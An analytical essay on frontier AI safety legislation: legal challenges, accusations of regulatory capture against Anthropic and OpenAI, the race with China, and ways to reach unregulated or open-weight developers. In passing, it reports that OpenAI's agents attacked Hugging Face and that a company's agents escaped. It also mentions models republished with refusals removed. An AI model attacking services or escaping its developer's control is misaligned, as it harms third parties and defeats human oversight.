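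Governments had a few months after publication in 2024 to ask the Court directly to annul the Act. A developer could still question the Act's legal basis when it challenges a fine. It would probably lose if the EU justified the Act by pointing to obstacles to trade, but would have a better chance if the EU pointed only to unequal safety costs.

The table sets out how the competition argument could support each law and where a challenger would do best to attack.

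| Law | Competition argument available | Proof needed | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A national minimum would stop careless developers from undercutting careful ones anywhere in the country | A rational basis, with no need for detailed findings | Undercutting doesn't explain why states should be unable to require more |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same national argument | The same rational basis | The same limit on state laws |
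| SB 53 | A common reporting duty would protect companies that already report fully | A real danger to residents and equal treatment of outside developers, with more proof if the law compels opinions | Published judgments about catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | The same argument, with none of the largest developers based in the state | The same as for SB 53 | Published judgments about catastrophic risk |
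| SB 315 | No developer could save money by skipping an audit | A local safety benefit that the burden on interstate trade doesn't clearly exceed | Limited evidence that audits reduce risk |
| EU AI Act | Differing national laws could give some developers lower costs | Likely obstacles to trade, or an appreciable distortion caused by differing laws | Little sign that states were about to pass conflicting rules for frontier models |

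## Rivals that a standard shuts out and rivals it cannot reach

Even a frontier safety law that survives every court challenge can bind the wrong firms. It may impose costs that only large developers can bear, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals. It may also bind American and European companies while leaving a competitor in China, or anyone who downloads a free model, unaffected. Both objections are hard to answer at once, because exempting small firms lowers their costs but leaves more rivals outside the rule.

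### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

*Regulatory capture* originally meant an agency coming to serve the industry it was created to control. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. People now also use the phrase when a company, hoping to hurt its competitors, persuades legislators to pass a rule. Critics of AI developers often mean this second sense, since no federal agency yet licenses AI models.

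In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might want such a rule even if it has to obey it too. They called the strategy *raising rivals' costs*. A company gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per sale. Unlike a price war, the strategy doesn't require anyone to sell at a loss, and it can work even if every rival stays in business.

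Suppose every roofing company must buy a safety certificate for £10,000 a year. A company that repairs 1,000 roofs a year pays £10 a roof, and one that repairs 50 pays £200. If the small companies raise their prices by £200, the large one can charge £150 more, keep its customers and earn an extra £140 a roof, or £140,000 a year. It would make this profit even if the certificate did nothing to stop falling tiles. But if customers refuse to pay more, the large company loses £10 a roof.

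A fixed compliance cost of $10 million is 0.1% of revenue for an AI developer earning $10 billion a year, but 20% for one earning $50 million. Audits and written safety frameworks are largely fixed costs, so they protect large companies from smaller rivals more than monitoring does, since the cost of monitoring grows with use.

Measuring the burden against revenue can overstate it for a young company with rich investors. For a developer that only just reaches the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act, $10 million is 20% of revenue but only about 3% of a year's AI spending.

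A company that openly asked for protection from cheaper rivals would get little sympathy, so it needs allies with a better reason. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, calls these allies Baptists and the self-interested supporters bootleggers, after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. In Yandle's account, regulation lasts when one group argues that a rule benefits the public and another wants the same rule for the money.

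In one of Yandle's examples, Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the station could have met the clean-air target by burning low-sulphur coal. The air may well have become cleaner, but mines with low-sulphur coal lost their advantage, and power companies had less reason to look for cheaper methods. Yandle prefers performance standards, which state the required result, how inspectors will measure it and the penalty for missing it. The roofer who uses nets instead of a scaffold could compete under such a standard. Yandle warns, though, that legislators can still favour particular producers by setting different targets for different products.

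The economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger studied American companies' lobbying between 1999 and 2020. According to Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, about two-thirds of the lobbying reports that took a clear position supported new regulation. Larger companies, and those with a larger market share, were more supportive. Klement thinks this is because compliance costs weigh more on their smaller competitors. But large companies may also be more supportive because they more often already do what the rule would require and dislike losing trade to firms that don't. The lobbying records don't show whether a company wants to raise its rivals' costs or is already careful and wants to stop rivals from undercutting it.

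### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

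Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left that job. He said Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. In September he called Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development a bid to form a cartel. Townhall added that Amodei had asked for audits but not for product liability. Audits cost a startup more relative to its size, whereas liability grows with the harm a company's products do, so Anthropic would pay more of it. Townhall also pointed out that some of Anthropic's early investors fund groups that campaign for AI regulation.

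Critics have made similar charges against OpenAI since Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AI companies needed regulation. Klement cites a New Yorker article suggesting that Altman was much keener to limit his competitors than to limit OpenAI. The newsletter amuse reports that OpenAI's lobbyists backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance was uneasy that the frontier companies themselves were asking for rules.

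The newsletter is partisan, but it describes a barrier that a size threshold wouldn't remove. If only three firms are qualified to audit AI developers and each has a nine-month queue, a developer that can afford the fee could still run out of money while it waits. Large companies can keep an auditor on retainer. The newsletter suggests that auditors publish their waiting times, give written reasons when a developer fails, and let that developer take its results to another auditor without starting again. These changes would help newcomers without weakening the test.

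Some critics think the companies' main worry is cheap Chinese models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, called the timing of the requests to slow down "very suspicious" because Chinese developers were undercutting American ones on price. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, said governments shouldn't let the companies form "a safety cartel". Neither thought the safety concerns were fake, and Loke said the companies had "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

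When Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objected that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his complaint that Amodei said much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. His objection is closer to the original meaning of regulatory capture, and exempting startups does not answer it.

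### What the companies reply

The companies mainly answer that the rules they support exempt small firms. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed to the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. A California Assembly committee had earlier set the threshold at $100 million, also to spare startups. Amodei added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by damaging them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that federal rules should target only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems.

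With a $500 million threshold, a $10 million cost can't exceed 2% of a covered company's revenue. This is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush startups. Amodei's point about customers is weaker. Most startups build products on Anthropic's models rather than compete with them, and a company could want thousands of healthy customers and still prefer that none of them train a frontier model.

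A size threshold also exempts small companies with dangerous models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one that cost an American rival roughly $100 million, although its total development costs were probably much higher. So some supporters would tie duties to what a model can do. In August 2026 Amodei said many of the rules he had favoured applied only to cutting-edge models, and that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. His remarks appear in Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

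Finding out what a model can do requires testing it, so duties tied to capability bring back some of the cost that the size threshold removed. Legislators often use computing power as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure. A government could instead run a cheap screening test itself and require the full $10 million of work only from developers whose models raise concern.

The companies also say they would have to obey the rules they support. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the release of a frontier model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary, reports that by November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use too. It argues that the outside testers would be Anthropic's friends.

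Supporting a rule that also binds you is weak evidence of good faith, since the large roofing company had to buy a certificate too. The evidence is stronger when the rule would burden the supporter more than its rivals. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones, but only if the new model advances the frontier. If Congress required the longer wait that Amodei recommends under the same condition, the law would slow whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. Requiring every developer to wait would instead tend to preserve the existing order, which would benefit the leader.

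### Evidence that would separate the motives

OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, when those models were taking business from them. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face that month. It is hard to tell from the timing whether concern about safety or about sales prompted the warnings, since either would have given a company reason to speak up then.

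The drafting record would be better evidence of a company's motive. A company with a commercial motive would likely ask for requirements that match what it already does and resist cheaper methods that work equally well, as a maker of scrubbers would resist low-sulphur coal. One with a safety motive would likely accept any method that passes the test. Anthropic's letters to Californian legislators would show whether it asked for the startup exemption before or after anyone accused it of wanting to hurt startups. Amodei's explanation fits either order. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

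Investigators could also check whether a company's position changes with its place in the market. Amodei was already asking the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. The charge would be stronger if he had first called for audits only after his company could easily afford them. Investigators could also look at the company's position on liability. A developer that supports fixed-cost audits but opposes paying for the harm its models do is choosing the remedy that burdens small rivals more. Townhall found only that one essay didn't mention liability, which is much weaker evidence than lobbying against it.

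A costly step that a company takes alone is more convincing than a proposal, but it can also have two explanations. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. The refusal may have kept its models from the Chinese military, but it also denied them to potential competitors.

Even knowing supporters' motives for certain wouldn't decide whether to pass a rule. Suppose a rule prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, costs developers $30 million, and costs customers $40 million because fewer companies compete for them. Society is $30 million better off even if every supporter cared only about profit. Now suppose a version that allowed cheaper methods would prevent the same harm but cost customers only $10 million, leaving society $60 million better off. Developers with a commercial motive will lobby for the first version, which would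 leave society $30 million worse off than the second.

The companies' motives matter more when legislators can't estimate these figures. If nobody outside the industry can tell whether a test works, legislators have to rely on the companies' judgment, and they should trust it less if the test would also remove a competitor. This is a reason to get a second opinion from someone with no financial interest in the rule, not to reject it. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and few people would abolish the rules.

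### Whether regulating first means losing the race

Sacks also argued that an American licensing agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". In this view, a domestic standard makes every domestic firm take safety precautions, but foreign firms that skip them can still undercut those firms.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the policy of dropping safety rules to reach the AI frontier first the "Regulation Sacrifice", and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true: the country gains a lasting lead by dropping the rules, the rules were slowing its companies substantially, and reaching the frontier first adds more to the country's safety than losing the rules takes away.

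Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is strong. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a popular ranking in which users compare models' answers, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. More recent estimates also suggest a short lead. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware cites a September report by Mozilla that put the gap at just over four months. Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These figures measure different gaps, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

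Abiri is less persuasive when he argues that safety rules hardly slow anyone down. He cites British financial companies that tested new products under a regulator's supervision and then raised more money than others, but the regulator may have accepted the most promising companies. He also notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows that a well-funded regulator is faster than a poorly funded one, but review still took months. He accepts that bad rules can do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

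He is right that China has constraints too. Since 2023, developers there have needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and the requirement delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But much of that scrutiny concerns political content, and the government dropped a plan to license every such service. A Chinese company may therefore lose as much time as an American one without doing the same work to guard against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

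On the last assumption, Abiri argues that when a country races without safeguards, its rivals soon gain the same dangerous capabilities, and it has weakened its own protections in the meantime. Rapid copying makes it less worthwhile to abandon safety for speed, but it also limits what a domestic standard can achieve. If an American developer prevents its model from helping with an attack, and an open-weight model with the same ability and no safeguards appears four months later, the standard has delayed access to that help by four months.

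Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but values a lead because it gives developers time to slow down. He therefore wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China while it seeks an agreement on safety. By his figures, a 90-day wait would equal a quarter to half of the American lead. The United States would lose less of its lead than that, because the wait would apply only to using a new model in research, but it couldn't impose many such delays before the lead was gone.

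### What each remedy can reach

A government can bar developers that don't meet its standard from selling to its residents, wherever those developers are based. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, to do this jointly. Developers would need testing before release and independent audits to sell in the combined market.

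Countries have more bargaining power if they impose a standard together. Suppose compliance costs a developer $40 million a year and it earns a profit of $15 million in each of five countries. It would leave any one country that imposed the standard alone, but it would comply to keep the $75 million it earns in all five. Developers can have bargaining power too, because a country that depends on the best American models will hesitate to give their developers a reason to leave. After the United States temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model in June 2026, the British government began to study what losing access to the best American models would cost.

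Conditions on sales do little about a model that people can download for free. Governments could instead place duties on the websites that host such models, the companies that rent out computers to run them, and the businesses that build them into products. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people publish versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, so that they answer harmful requests. Many are available on Hugging Face. Requiring hosts to remove the most dangerous ones would make them harder to find, though anyone who already had a copy could keep it.

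The most capable open-weight models need a lot of computing power, so many users have to rent it, which gives a government some control for now. But Abiri reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold in about two years, and a model that needs a data centre today may later run in an office. If the law applies only to deployers, developers may leave the safety work to them, as in Laufer's model.

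A government could instead charge foreign AI developers for skipping safety, much as the EU charges importers for carbon emissions. The EU's carbon border scheme makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay roughly what European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A European steelmaker therefore shouldn't lose sales merely because a foreign one pollutes for free. Similarly, if domestic AI developers spend €2 of every €100 of sales on safety and a foreign one spends nothing, the government could charge the foreign one €2 on every €100 of sales.

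The border charge would cancel the difference in cost, but it would suit AI badly. A developer that skips testing also gains time, and a 2% charge doesn't take away a two-month head start. A model that is free to download has no sales to charge. Above all, a developer could pay and still release a dangerous model, so the charge would do more for fairness than for public safety. It would work better if a developer could avoid it only by meeting the standard, but a government confident enough to check that could make the standard a condition of sale instead.

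Only an agreement between states could govern what a foreign developer does at home, including how it uses models it never sells. Each government would have to enforce the common standard on its own companies, and the others would need a way to check that it had. Abiri is gloomy about the record so far. The declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, committed governments to little beyond meeting again. The incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 is more practical, but it covers accidents, not the precautions that might prevent them.

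| Remedy | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Foreign developers that want customers in the market | Free downloads, sales elsewhere, and models that foreign companies use only internally |
| Duties on hosts and deployers | Open-weight models on domestic websites, on rented computers and in commercial products | People who run a model on their own machines or on foreign servers |
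| Border charges | The cost advantage of foreign developers that sell in the market | Free models, the advantage of an early release, and the danger itself if a developer pays instead of complying |
| Agreement between states | Foreign developers at home, including their internal use of models | States that don't join or don't enforce, and models already published |

### When partial coverage helps

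Whether a standard is worth imposing on only some developers depends partly on how the harm happens. If the danger is that a company's own agents escape, as OpenAI's did, each developer adds its own risk. With six equally risky developers, a standard that makes five safe removes five-sixths of the danger, provided the sixth doesn't grow.

Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker needs only one model. If a careless developer's model is just as useful and easy to obtain, a determined attacker will switch to it, and the standard will stop only people who wouldn't bother to look for an alternative. The standard may still be worthwhile. Suppose 100 people would misuse the regulated models, and safeguards block them all. If 60 give up and 40 switch, the number of people misusing models falls from 100 to 40, although those 40 are probably the most dangerous.

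Customers may move to unregulated rivals too. Environmental economists call a similar effect leakage, when polluting production shifts abroad. Suppose regulated developers serve 100 customers and cause 10 units of harm per customer, or 1,000 in total. A standard cuts this to 2 per customer, but some customers leave for an unregulated rival that causes 10. If 20 leave, total harm is 360, so the standard still prevents most of it. If the rival instead causes 40 per customer because it takes almost no precautions, total harm is 960 when 20 leave and exceeds the original 1,000 once 22 leave. A legislature should therefore worry most about leakage where regulated companies were already fairly careful and the unregulated alternative is much more dangerous.

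A delay can be useful even if the unregulated rival eventually catches up. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, software companies may have had enough time to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. The same delay would be much less useful against a new virus, since even the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public.
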